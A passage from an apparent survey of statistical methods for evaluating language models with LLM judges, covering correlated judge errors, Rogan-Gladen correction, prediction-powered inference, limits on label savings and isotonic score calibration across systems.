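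| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Without labels, an evaluator can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice because it protects against picking a bad one. On the main task, the average judge was right on 67.5% of items, 4.5 points below the panel. However, a panel is much less reliable than its size suggests.

Using different model families helped little. The average error correlation was 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also increased the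 correlation.

Rao and Callison-Burch found much the same with newer judges. No jury that took the median of its members' verdicts was significantly more accurate than the most accurate single judge. The LLM judges also repeated nearly all of Jev's confident mistakes, so a second judge can agree with a confident verdict that is wrong.

Judges become even less independent when they read one another's work. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes Yuxiang Wei and colleagues' study of 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, eight AI reviewers agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers did. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

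These correlations concern errors on single items. Some of those errors cancel when evaluators compare systems, but favouritism that all the judges share remains, however large the panel is.

### Recovering a ranking from two grades

Under some conditions, judge scores alone determine the true ranking. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out these conditions for judges that score each response separately. They assumed an unlimited number of responses, so their results concern what one can learn from the scores in principle.

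With two grades, such as pass and fail, the key assumption is *constancy*, meaning that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system. The judge must also be more likely to fail an incorrect answer than a correct one. By the earlier formula p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ, a higher pass rate then always means higher accuracy, so ranking the systems doesn't require knowing q₀ or J, although their accuracies remain unknown.

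A weaker version of constancy allows a judge to treat its own answers differently. Vossler and colleagues prove that one can still recover the ranking with at least two such judges and four systems. Suppose the four systems are C, D and the judges J and K, and D is better than C. Judge J passes 50% of C's answers, 70% of D's and 65% of K's, which puts K three-quarters of the way from C to D. Judge K passes 40% of C's answers, 50% of D's and 44% of J's, which puts J two-fifths of the way from C to D. K is therefore better than J, and the calculation uses neither judge's score for itself.

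This method handles self-preference but not a bias towards or against other systems. In the earlier example with 70% and 65% accuracy, B had the higher pass rate because the judge was worse at catching its mistakes. Constancy fails in that case, and a second judge with the same weakness would confirm the wrong order. The five judges that scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than voters did may also violate constancy.

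### Why three grades are harder

With three or more grades, the true ranking may be impossible to recover even if the judge treats every system the same way. Suppose a judge gives two systems these grades, where 3 is the best:

| Grade given | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the judge is perfect, B is better. But a strict judge might grade every true 1 correctly, give half of true 2s a 1, and give half of true 3s a 2. That judge would produce the same table if all of A's answers deserved a 2, and 60% of B's deserved a 1 and 40% a 3. The true averages would then be 2.0 for A and 1.8 for B, so A would be better.

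Both explanations fit the scores exactly. Under both, the judge is consistent across systems and less likely to give the lowest grade to better answers. Collecting more scores would only confirm the percentages in the table, so it wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Vossler and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. With two grades, each system is a point on a line, and its position gives its rank. With three grades, each system is a point inside a triangle whose corners represent how the judge grades true 1s, 2s and 3s. Without labels, the positions of the corners are unknown, and moving them can change which system has the higher true average.

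Merging grades 2 and 3 into a single "pass" does not restore the guarantee, because the judge's sensitivity still varies between systems with different mixes of true 2s and 3s. The strict judge fails half of true 2s but no true 3s, so its sensitivity would be 50% on A, whose answers are all true 2s, and 100% on B, whose good answers are all true 3s.

Prior knowledge can narrow the possible explanations. For example, if earlier tests show that the judge rarely marks answers down, the explanation in which B ranks higher becomes more plausible. Vossler and colleagues express this kind of knowledge as Bayesian priors and vary them to see whether the ranking changes. They report that this increased the coverage of their uncertainty estimates by 30% in some cases. The result still depends on the priors, so it is most useful when the ranking stays the same under all reasonable ones. If the grade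 distributions are very different, they can also determine the ranking regardless of the priors.

### Weighting judges by discrimination

Some ranking models estimate the reliability of each judge from the verdicts themselves. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extended the Bradley-Terry model in this way. The probability that judge k prefers system A to system B is

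P = σ(γₖ × [s(A) − s(B)]),

where s is a system's strength, σ again converts the total to a probability, and γₖ is the judge's *discrimination*, or sensitivity to differences in strength. If A is stronger by 1, a judge with γ = 2 picks A 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.1 only 52.5% of the time. The model estimates strengths and discriminations together, so a judge whose verdicts look almost random has little influence on the ranking.

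In one experiment, the estimated discriminations of eight judges ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. Xu and colleagues also used ten judges to rank 20 older Chatbot Arena models and compared the result with a ranking based on human votes. Weighting the judges raised the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4's score was only 0.003 above Claude-v1's, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

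Other gains are harder to interpret because they were measured against the weighted model's own ranking on the full data. In a test with six weaker judges and two stronger ones, for example, weighting raised the correlation with that ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This shows that the method can come close to its full-data ranking with less data, but not that the ranking is correct.

The model assumes that the judges' errors are independent once it has accounted for system strength and each judge's discrimination. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work. To see the problem, suppose every judge responds to a system's true quality T plus a bonus c for its style. The judge's verdicts then depend on

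γₖ × [T(A) + c(A) − T(B) − c(B)].

The model fits these verdicts perfectly by setting s equal to T + c, and nothing in the data indicates that s includes a style bonus. If A is better by 0.5 but B's bonus is larger by 1, B scores 0.5 higher.

Adding an unbiased judge may not help. Suppose three judges share the bias and prefer B, while a fourth responds only to quality and prefers A. Since γ must be positive, the model cannot reverse the fourth judge's verdicts to fit the consensus. The best fit puts that judge's γ near zero, so the only correct verdicts barely affect the ranking. "Discrimination" therefore measures agreement with the panel's own ranking, as Xu and colleagues note, not correctness.

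### Weak judges and a few labels

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues that even weak judges are worth keeping when labelled examples are available and the goal is an accurate probability that a response is better. The theoretical argument is sound. The best possible predictor can ignore an extra verdict, so adding one cannot make its prediction worse.

Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time, another is right only 30% of the time, and their errors are independent. The weaker judge's verdicts are still informative because they are usually the opposite of the truth. If the two judges disagree, the stronger one is right with probability

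(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 90%.

If they agree, the probability falls to 63%. The weak judge never changes the predicted winner, but it helps show which predictions to trust.

Without labels, an evaluator could not use the weak judge in this way. A pair of judges that are right 20% and 70% of the time would agree just as often as a pair that are right 80% and 30% of the time. A few dozen labels would usually be enough to tell these two cases apart.

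Li tested the idea on four sets of response pairs with known answers, using between 38 and 174 judges. After calibration on labelled pairs, the full panel gave better probabilities on every set than the three or five most accurate judges alone. However, the ten most accurate judges did about as well as the full panel on LLMBar.

The reported sizes of these gains are doubtful. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs, the full panel's average log loss after calibration was 0.016. Every wrong prediction adds at least 0.69 to the total, so at most 2.3% of predictions could have been wrong. Before calibration, the panel was wrong on 26% of pairs. Calibration rescales the panel's combined score, which seems unlikely to remove nearly all the errors.

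Li's results are also compatible with Kohli's finding that more judges add little accuracy. In Li's experiments, keeping only the three best judges raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.9% to 80.3% before calibration. Kohli used labels to weight judges by accuracy, but this improved on majority voting by at most 0.2 percentage points. Li's argument for including weak judges is about confidence in single verdicts, and the experiments did not test whether those judges improve a ranking of systems.

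For a ranking, labels mainly help show which judges to trust. Han and Kim recommend a small human-labelled set for this purpose. In their data, 25 votes per pair reliably recovered the voters' preference in 15 of the 23 pairs, while up to 100 of Luna's verdicts did so in only seven.

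## Correcting right-or-wrong verdicts with labelled examples

An evaluator can use labelled examples to estimate how often a judge passes correct responses and how often it passes incorrect ones. With these two rates, a short formula converts the judge's pass rate for a system into an estimate of that system's accuracy. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, where a test misses some cases of a disease and flags some healthy people.

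### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The starting point is the earlier formula for a judge's expected pass rate, p = (1 − q₀) + Jθ. The term 1 − q₀ is the pass rate of a system that is always wrong. Subtracting it from p and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a pass rate of 60% becomes (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 50%.

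The correction gives the right result for the earlier comparison of systems A and B if the evaluator uses the judge's error rates on each system. A's pass rate of 66% becomes (0.66 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 70%. B's pass rate of 72.5% became 78.1% when corrected with the error rates for A, but it becomes (0.725 + 0.6 − 1)/0.5 = 65% with the judge's actual specificity on B, 0.6. A then leads by five points, which is the true difference.

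In practice, the error rates come from a labelled sample. The evaluator estimates sensitivity from the labelled responses that are correct and specificity from those that are incorrect. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of responses that have only a judge verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of responses labelled incorrect and correct. More verdicts shrink the first term. The other two terms depend on the labels, so scoring more responses with the judge doesn't change them, and the interval has to include them.

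Small samples can also hide uncertainty. If a judge passes all 12 of the labelled correct responses, its estimated sensitivity is 1 and the last term vanishes. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each labelled group. In their simulations, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, their 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage at every accuracy they tried. Intervals around the raw pass rate had almost no coverage, except at a few accuracies. On Chatbot Arena data with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the corrected intervals covered six models' win rates among human voters in 95% to 99% of random splits, and were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

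Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels can bring the width of an accuracy interval below 0.1, but their example is favourable. The judge passes 30% of responses, the same share it would pass if the system were always wrong, so the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. For a system that is right half the time, the same judge and 200 labels give an interval about 0.18 wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

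Averaging those 200 labels and ignoring the judge would give ±7 points, which is more precise than the estimate that uses the judge. For a system with 50% accuracy and a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction is more precise than labels alone only if both rates are above about 0.85. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval.

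Choosing how many correct and incorrect responses to label can narrow the interval. When most responses are correct, the formula gives more weight to uncertainty in the sensitivity, so the evaluator should usually label more correct responses than incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the rough error rates to decide how to split the remaining labels.

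No division of the budget helps much when J is close to zero. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the estimated accuracy. The evaluator also has to estimate J, and an estimate from a few dozen labels could easily be 0.2 or negative.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids dividing by J. It starts from the labels and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which responses the evaluator happened to label:

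estimate = average label + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled responses − judge's pass rate on labelled responses).

Suppose an evaluator labels 100 of a system's responses and finds 54 correct. The judge passes 64 of those 100 but only 60% of several thousand others. The labelled responses were probably a little better than average, so 54% probably overstates the system's accuracy. The original version of PPI sets the weight λ to 1 and gives 54 + (60 − 64) = 50%. This equals the judge's 60% pass rate on the other responses minus the 10 points by which the judge overrated the labelled ones.

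Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, proposed estimating the best λ from the data. When there are far more unlabelled responses than labelled ones, the best weight for right-or-wrong verdicts is

λ = P(correct | judge passes) − P(correct | judge fails).

If the judge again has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, and the system is right half the time, 75% of the responses the judge passes are correct, as are 12.5% of those it fails. The weight is the difference between these proportions, 0.625, so the estimate in the example becomes 54 − 0.625 × 4 = 51.5%.

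If the judge's verdicts carry no information, responses that it passes are no more likely to be correct than those it fails. PPI++ then gives the verdicts zero weight, and its estimate is the average label. As the judge gets worse, PPI++ relies more on the labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes unstable.

The table compares the methods for a system that is right half the time, with 200 labels and unlimited verdicts. The weaker judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.6. The figures follow from the large-sample variance formulas.

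| Method | 95% margin, judge with J = 0.6 | 95% margin, judge with J = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.9 points | ±33.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | ±8.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points | ±6.8 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the ranking of the three corrections by precision holds generally. With enough data, PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI, and PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no other well-behaved estimator based on the same data is more precise than PPI++ for right-or-wrong verdicts in large samples. Maximum likelihood, which fits the accuracy and both error rates to all the data at once, is equally precise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a constrained version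 of maximum likelihood that also allows error rates to vary between kinds of output.

In simulations with the weaker judge from the table, Chen and colleagues found that Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, each including Claude Opus 4. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, compared the responses, and a random tenth of the human votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ covered the human win rate close to 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Rogan-Gladen intervals always covered it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervals around the judge's raw win rate had 0% coverage in several cases.

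These results show that PPI++ is the best of the corrections, but they don't show that using the judges was better than using the labels alone. Each pair had only 41 to 49 labels. By the usual formula, averaging that many labels gives a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the intervals from PPI++.

### When there are few labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals always improve on those from labels alone. That guarantee holds only in large samples, because PPI++ has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what this costs. If judge scores and labels are normally distributed and verdicts are unlimited, PPI++ beats labels alone only when their correlation exceeds

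1 / √(n − 2),

where n is now the number of labels. With 20 labels the threshold is 0.24, and with 200 it is 0.07.

Right-or-wrong verdicts are not normally distributed, but the formula is a useful rough guide. In Chen and colleagues' data, both judges had an estimated J of 0.14 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3 235B. That implies a correlation of about 0.14 with the votes, just below the threshold of 0.15 for 49 labels, so the judges probably did not help for that pair.

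Reusing the labels also makes the intervals too narrow. Mani and colleagues prove that the standard variance estimate for PPI++ is never higher than the one for labels alone, even when PPI++ is less precise. In a test on protein data, where predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, PPI++ intervals built with 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

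Cross-fitting removes the bias. The evaluator splits the labels into two halves, uses each half to choose λ for the other, and averages the two estimates. This also gives more reliable intervals, but each λ comes from half as many labels, so the correlation has to be higher before the judge helps. With 20 labels and a judge that answers at random, the cross-fitted estimate has 11% more variance than an estimate from the labels alone.

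### When the labelled responses are different

PPI++ also requires the labelled responses to be a random sample of the ones under evaluation. Rogan-Gladen doesn't need a random sample if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 passes 45% of an old batch that was 25% correct, so it overrates that batch by 20 points. On a new batch that is 50% correct, it passes 60%, an error of 10 points. PPI would subtract the old 20-point error and estimate 40%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 50%.

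Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. They fixed the accuracy of the new responses at 50% and varied the accuracy of the labelled ones from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased, so it can be the better choice for monitoring a system whose accuracy changes, despite its wide intervals.

Constant error rates for the judge are a strong assumption, because models may make more mistakes on harder questions, and those mistakes may be harder to spot. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and averaging the results. This requires more labelled examples and doesn't help if the cause of the difference is unknown.

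### Using one system's labels for another

The same assumption would allow an evaluator to label one system's responses and correct every other system for free. This is *shared calibration*, as opposed to *system-specific calibration*, in which each system has its own labels. With shared error rates, the correction to a comparison is very simple:

corrected gap = (p(A) − p(B)) / J.

Since J is positive for any useful judge, dividing by it makes the gap between the systems larger but doesn't change which system is ahead. If raw scores put the wrong system ahead, shared calibration will too. The confidence interval widens along with the gap, so a wrong result that was statistically significant usually stays significant.

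Switching to PPI++ does not solve this problem. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ uses another system's labels, the only weight that removes the bias is 1/J, which makes the estimate identical to the Rogan-Gladen estimate.

Fiedler simulated two systems with a true gap of 5 points. J was 0.3 on the weaker system, and Fiedler gradually raised it on the stronger one. By the time J differed by 0.3 between the systems, shared calibration had more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. System-specific PPI++ remained fairly stable.

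### A confident result in the wrong direction

Fiedler then tested real judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The labelled examples came from a random third of the questions.

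For shared calibration, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were a model already in use and Gemma 3 a possible replacement. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models, and system-specific Rogan-Gladen used twice as many. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 |
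|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen, system-specific | −0.2 | −6.6 | −3.7 | −0.8 |
| PPI++, system-specific | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

In biology, raw verdicts and shared calibration both put Qwen ahead, and all of their 95% intervals excluded zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen but only 0.09 on Gemma 3. Applying Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen to Gemma 3 gave an estimated accuracy of 24%, when Gemma 3's true accuracy was 77%.

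Most of the difference was in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct responses and Gemma 4 passed 98%, but both judges passed only 75% of Gemma 3's. Because judges from two different companies showed the same drop, the cause may be how Gemma 3 presented its reasoning, though Fiedler did not test this.

System-specific Rogan-Gladen removed the false certainty, but its intervals were too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large as judge, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overestimated its lead, and most of its intervals lay entirely above the true gap. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimates.

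PPI++ is close to unbiased in theory, so the exaggeration may come from an unlucky split of the questions. When J is low, PPI++ relies mainly on the labels, and both judges used the same labelled questions. If Gemma 3 did unusually well on those, both estimates would be too high. Qwen's results also point to an unusual split, because correcting its scores with its own labels gave 58% with Mistral Large as judge, but its true accuracy was 72%. One split cannot show how often errors of this size would occur.

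### Checking whether the judge treats both systems alike

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. This check would have given a clear warning in biology, where the difference with Mistral Large was −0.29 (confidence interval −0.46 to −0.13).

Mathematics is a harder case. The two models were almost equally accurate, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference included zero for both judges. Shared calibration still put Qwen ahead by 6 to 9 points, and its intervals excluded a tie. System-specific PPI++ estimated a gap of less than a point, and its intervals included the true value.

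The check missed this partly because it needs many labels. Even with 430 labelled mathematics questions per model, the interval for the difference in J under Mistral Large ran from −0.25 to +0.02. An interval that includes zero may therefore also include differences large enough to decide a close comparison.

The check can also fail even with unlimited labels, because J combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. Suppose a judge has sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 on one system, and sensitivity 0.7 and specificity 0.9 on another. J is 0.6 on both. If both systems are 70% accurate, the judge passes 72% of the first system's responses and 52% of the second's. Shared calibration widens this false gap from 20 points to 33.

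Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why both error rates matter. If an evaluator corrects system A with error rates from system B, the estimate of A's accuracy is off by

[θ(A) × (q₁(A) − q₁(B)) − (1 − θ(A)) × (q₀(A) − q₀(B))] / J(B).

In mathematics, Mistral Large's sensitivity and specificity were each 0.06 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. With Gemma 3's accuracy of 0.738 and a J of 0.519 on Qwen, the formula gives a bias of about −5 points, which accounts for most of the 7-point error in Gemma 3's estimated accuracy. The interval for the difference in sensitivity (−0.10 to −0.02) excluded zero, so an evaluator who checked the two rates separately would have seen the problem, which did not show in J.

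A raw comparison can also be right by luck. Fiedler found that Mistral Large, with a J below 0.2 on each model, overrated both by nearly the same amount on law questions. The raw gap between them was therefore +2.5 points, almost exactly the true +2.6, while shared calibration inflated it to +12.6. In engineering, the same judge's raw gap was +9.3 points, when the true gap was +1.2. It is impossible to tell from the raw scores alone which subject has the accurate comparison.

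Checking for equal error rates requires labels from every system, so shared calibration reduces labelling much less than expected. The evaluator may need fewer labels later by reusing the error rates for further tests of the same systems, but a new system needs its own check. For pairwise judging, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly proposes using a few trusted labels to test, for each judge, feature and task, the assumption used to separate quality from the judge's preferences about presentation.

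### How many labels a judge can save

Even when the correction works perfectly, the saving is limited. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for right-or-wrong verdicts, n labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels on the system under evaluation. PPI++ with the ideal weight reaches this limit when verdicts are unlimited.

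The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the oracle on at least half of the responses, but no more often than the system it assesses is right. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

For example, if a judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and the system is 70% accurate, ρ² is 0.60 and 200 labels are worth about 500. If the system is 95% accurate, ρ² falls to 0.25 and 200 labels are worth about 270. The judge is wrong on 10% of responses and the stronger system on 5%, so about 68% of the stronger system's responses that the judge fails are actually correct.

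A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. If a system is 90% accurate and a judge passes a random 90% of its responses, the judge's verdicts match the oracle's labels 82% of the time. The pass rate is also an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy. But the verdicts are uncorrelated with correctness, so using them does not reduce the number of labels needed.

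Dorner and colleagues measured how far judges could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and MT-Bench. Judges more than doubled the effective number of labels only when a leading model of the time assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In most other cases on MMLU, the gain was well below a factor of two. The models are from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the system, not on how good either is in absolute terms.

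### Why the strongest systems are hardest to judge

A newly released model may be better than any judge available to assess it. Without labels, its extra correct answers can lower its score. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and uses its own answers as the key. System X is right on the same 80 and five others, and system Y is right on the same 80 and 15 others. Their true scores are 85% and 95%, but the judge gives X 95% and Y 85%, because X shares 15 of its wrong answers and Y shares only five.

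Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens when there are two possible answers and every system is right wherever the judge is right. They illustrated it on MMLU, using GPT-4's answers, which were 84% accurate, as the answer key. To create stronger systems with known accuracy, they corrected some of the mistakes in Claude Sonnet's answers. Scoring these systems against GPT-4's answers reversed their order.

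Dorner and colleagues also ranked the ten best models on HELM, a public leaderboard, by comparing their responses with answers from Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate. This changed the order considerably without fully reversing it. A judge that reads each response, instead of comparing it with its own answer, may make different errors. But they also prove that a judge that agrees with the oracle on 85% of each system's responses could still misorder systems up to 30 points apart, so agreement alone gives little protection against misranking.

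The limit on savings assumes that the oracle labels are binary (right or wrong), that the evaluator labels a uniform random sample, and that the estimate must be unbiased without using a model of which prompts are hard. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for PPI++ there. Dividing the prompts into groups and sampling within each can avoid the theorem's limit, but in their tests on strong models it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with sampling the same groups without a judge.

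For pairwise judging, the system's score in the theorem is its win rate. Two closely matched systems each win about half of their comparisons. Even a mediocre judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem does not apply, but the savings can still be small. With a win rate of 50% and equal error rates in both directions, a judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs reduces the number of labels needed by only 16%. To halve the number, it would have to agree on about 85%.

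Larger reductions in the number of labels needed are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates, the limit on the reduction rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A specialised judge trained on plentiful data could also allow a reduction of more than a factor of two, even when evaluating the strongest systems.

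## Calibrating numerical scores and testing the calibration on each system

Many judges score responses on a scale, and converting the score to a pass or fail discards information. If the pass mark is 7 out of 10, the Rogan-Gladen correction treats a 7 and a 10 as the same verdict, even if responses scored 10 are correct far more often. A calibration map avoids this by giving each score its own expected label. Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, fits such a map on a small labelled sample, then uses fresh labels to test whether the map also works for other systems.

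### From scores to an estimated level

The judge scores all of a system's responses, and the evaluator collects oracle labels for a random sample of them. Suppose the sample contains 100 responses, with labels from 0 to 1.

| Judge score | Labelled responses | Average label | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

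Responses scored 7 have better labels than those scored 8, probably by chance. *Isotonic regression* finds the map that fits the labels with the least squared error while never falling as the score rises. Here it merges the 7s and 8s and gives both their joint average, 0.60. Merging leaves the sample's average unchanged at 0.68.

The evaluator then applies the map to every response and averages the results. If 15% of the system's 2,000 responses scored 6, 25% scored 7, 20% scored 8 and 40% scored 9, the average is

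0.15 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.65.

The last step adds the mean residual, to correct any remaining bias in the map. On the labels used to fit an isotonic map, the residuals always average exactly zero, so they reveal nothing. Landesberg and Narayan instead split the labelled prompts into groups, refit the map without each group in turn, and compute that group's residuals from the refitted map. If these average −0.01, the final estimate is 0.64. In general,

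estimate = average of f(S) over all responses + average of [Y − f₋(S)] over labelled responses,

where S is the judge score, Y is the oracle label, f is the map and f₋ is the version fitted without that response's group. This is prediction-powered inference with a calibrated score in place of the verdict and a weight of 1. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) sets similar conditions for its own audits: no prediction may use the label of the case it predicts, and the evaluator must know each case's probability of selection.

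The map can also use response length. The evaluator first fits a smooth function that predicts the label from score and length, then ranks the responses by that prediction and fits an isotonic map from rank to label. Two responses with the same judge score can then get different values, which helps if, among responses scored 8, long ones have worse labels than short ones.

More flexible corrections need more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a straight-line correction with a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution of scores. With 100 labels, the straight-line correction reproduced the distribution of labels better than the neural network and was about as accurate on single items. With 1,500 labels, the neural network was better on every measure.

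### Uncertainty in the map

A different set of 100 labels would have produced a slightly different map, and the confidence interval must allow for this. Landesberg and Narayan use a *bootstrap*. In each of 2,000 rounds, they draw prompts at random with replacement, refit the map on the labelled ones and recalculate the estimate. The middle 95% of these estimates form the interval.

Intervals that treated the map as exact had coverage of at most 52%. A jackknife, which refits the map with one group of labels left out at a time, raised coverage to between 70% and 89%. It widened the intervals but did not correct the estimate. The bootstrap with the residual correction reached 93% to 99% coverage.

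When labels are scarce, the map can contribute most of the uncertainty. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, it accounted for about 90% of the variance. Landesberg and Narayan approximate the total as

variance = σ²_eval/n + σ²_cal/m,

where n is the number of judged responses, m is the number of labels, and the two σ² terms describe the variation from sampling responses and from fitting the map. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

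m/n = √[(cost of a judge score / cost of a label) × (σ²_cal / σ²_eval)].

In their example, a label costs about 16 times as much as a judge score, and the best share of responses to label is 17%. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts and 50 labels (5%) could spend the same money on about 480 prompts and 80 labels, which would reduce the variance by about a quarter.

### The transport condition

So far, the labels have come from the system under evaluation. The larger saving comes from fitting the map on system A and reusing it for system B. Any label equals the calibrated score plus the residual, so averaging over all of B's responses gives

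true level of B = average calibrated score of B + r(B),

where r(B) is B's mean residual under A's map. The average calibrated score is therefore an unbiased estimate of B's level exactly when r(B) is zero. This is the *transport condition*. It doesn't require the map to be right for every response, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

The residual correction removes B's bias only if the residuals come from B. Adding A's mean residual corrects the map for A but does not correct r(B).

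For a comparison, subtracting the two equations gives

calibrated gap = true gap − [r(A) − r(B)].

If the calibrated scores have the same residual error on systems A and B, the errors cancel when the two are compared, just as equal judge errors do. But fitting the calibration map on A makes its residual, r(A), close to zero, so any bias on B appears in full in the estimated difference between the systems.

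The condition can fail even when both systems answer identical prompts, because the judge may treat their styles differently. It can also fail when B's scores fall outside the range of A's. In the example above, the map has no labels below a score of 6, so it also gives 0.40 to a response scored 2. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* points out that extra judges cannot make up for missing calibration data unless the evaluator adds assumptions about the judges' errors.

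### Testing the condition and refusing level claims

To test the condition, the evaluator labels a fresh random sample of B's responses, computes the residuals under A's map, and uses a t-test to check whether their average differs from zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per system. When testing several systems, they divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction).

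If a system fails the calibration test, the evaluator should not use the reused map to report its level. Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting the estimated size and direction of the bias, then either fitting a new map on the system's own labels or relying on the labels alone. They also refuse to claim a level when more than 5% of a system's scores fall outside the labelled range and the map is flat at its ends. A ranking may still be usable in either case.

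Labels used to fit a calibration map cannot also be used to test it. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to align the scores of three LLM judges with those of an expert panel, based on 300 panel scores of model diagnoses and 30 of ward diagnoses. The judges' average scores then matched the panel's, but the paper notes that this was true by construction. The match does not show whether the same maps would work for another model. The judges had been stricter than the panel, so calibration raised their scores. Because the maximum stayed at 5, the scores also moved closer together.

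### The Arena benchmark

In the main benchmark of 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as oracle, Landesberg and Narayan fitted the map on Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt and applied it to four other systems:

- a rerun of the same model and prompt
- the same model with a prompt to imagine parallel universes and choose the response that would most improve the user's life
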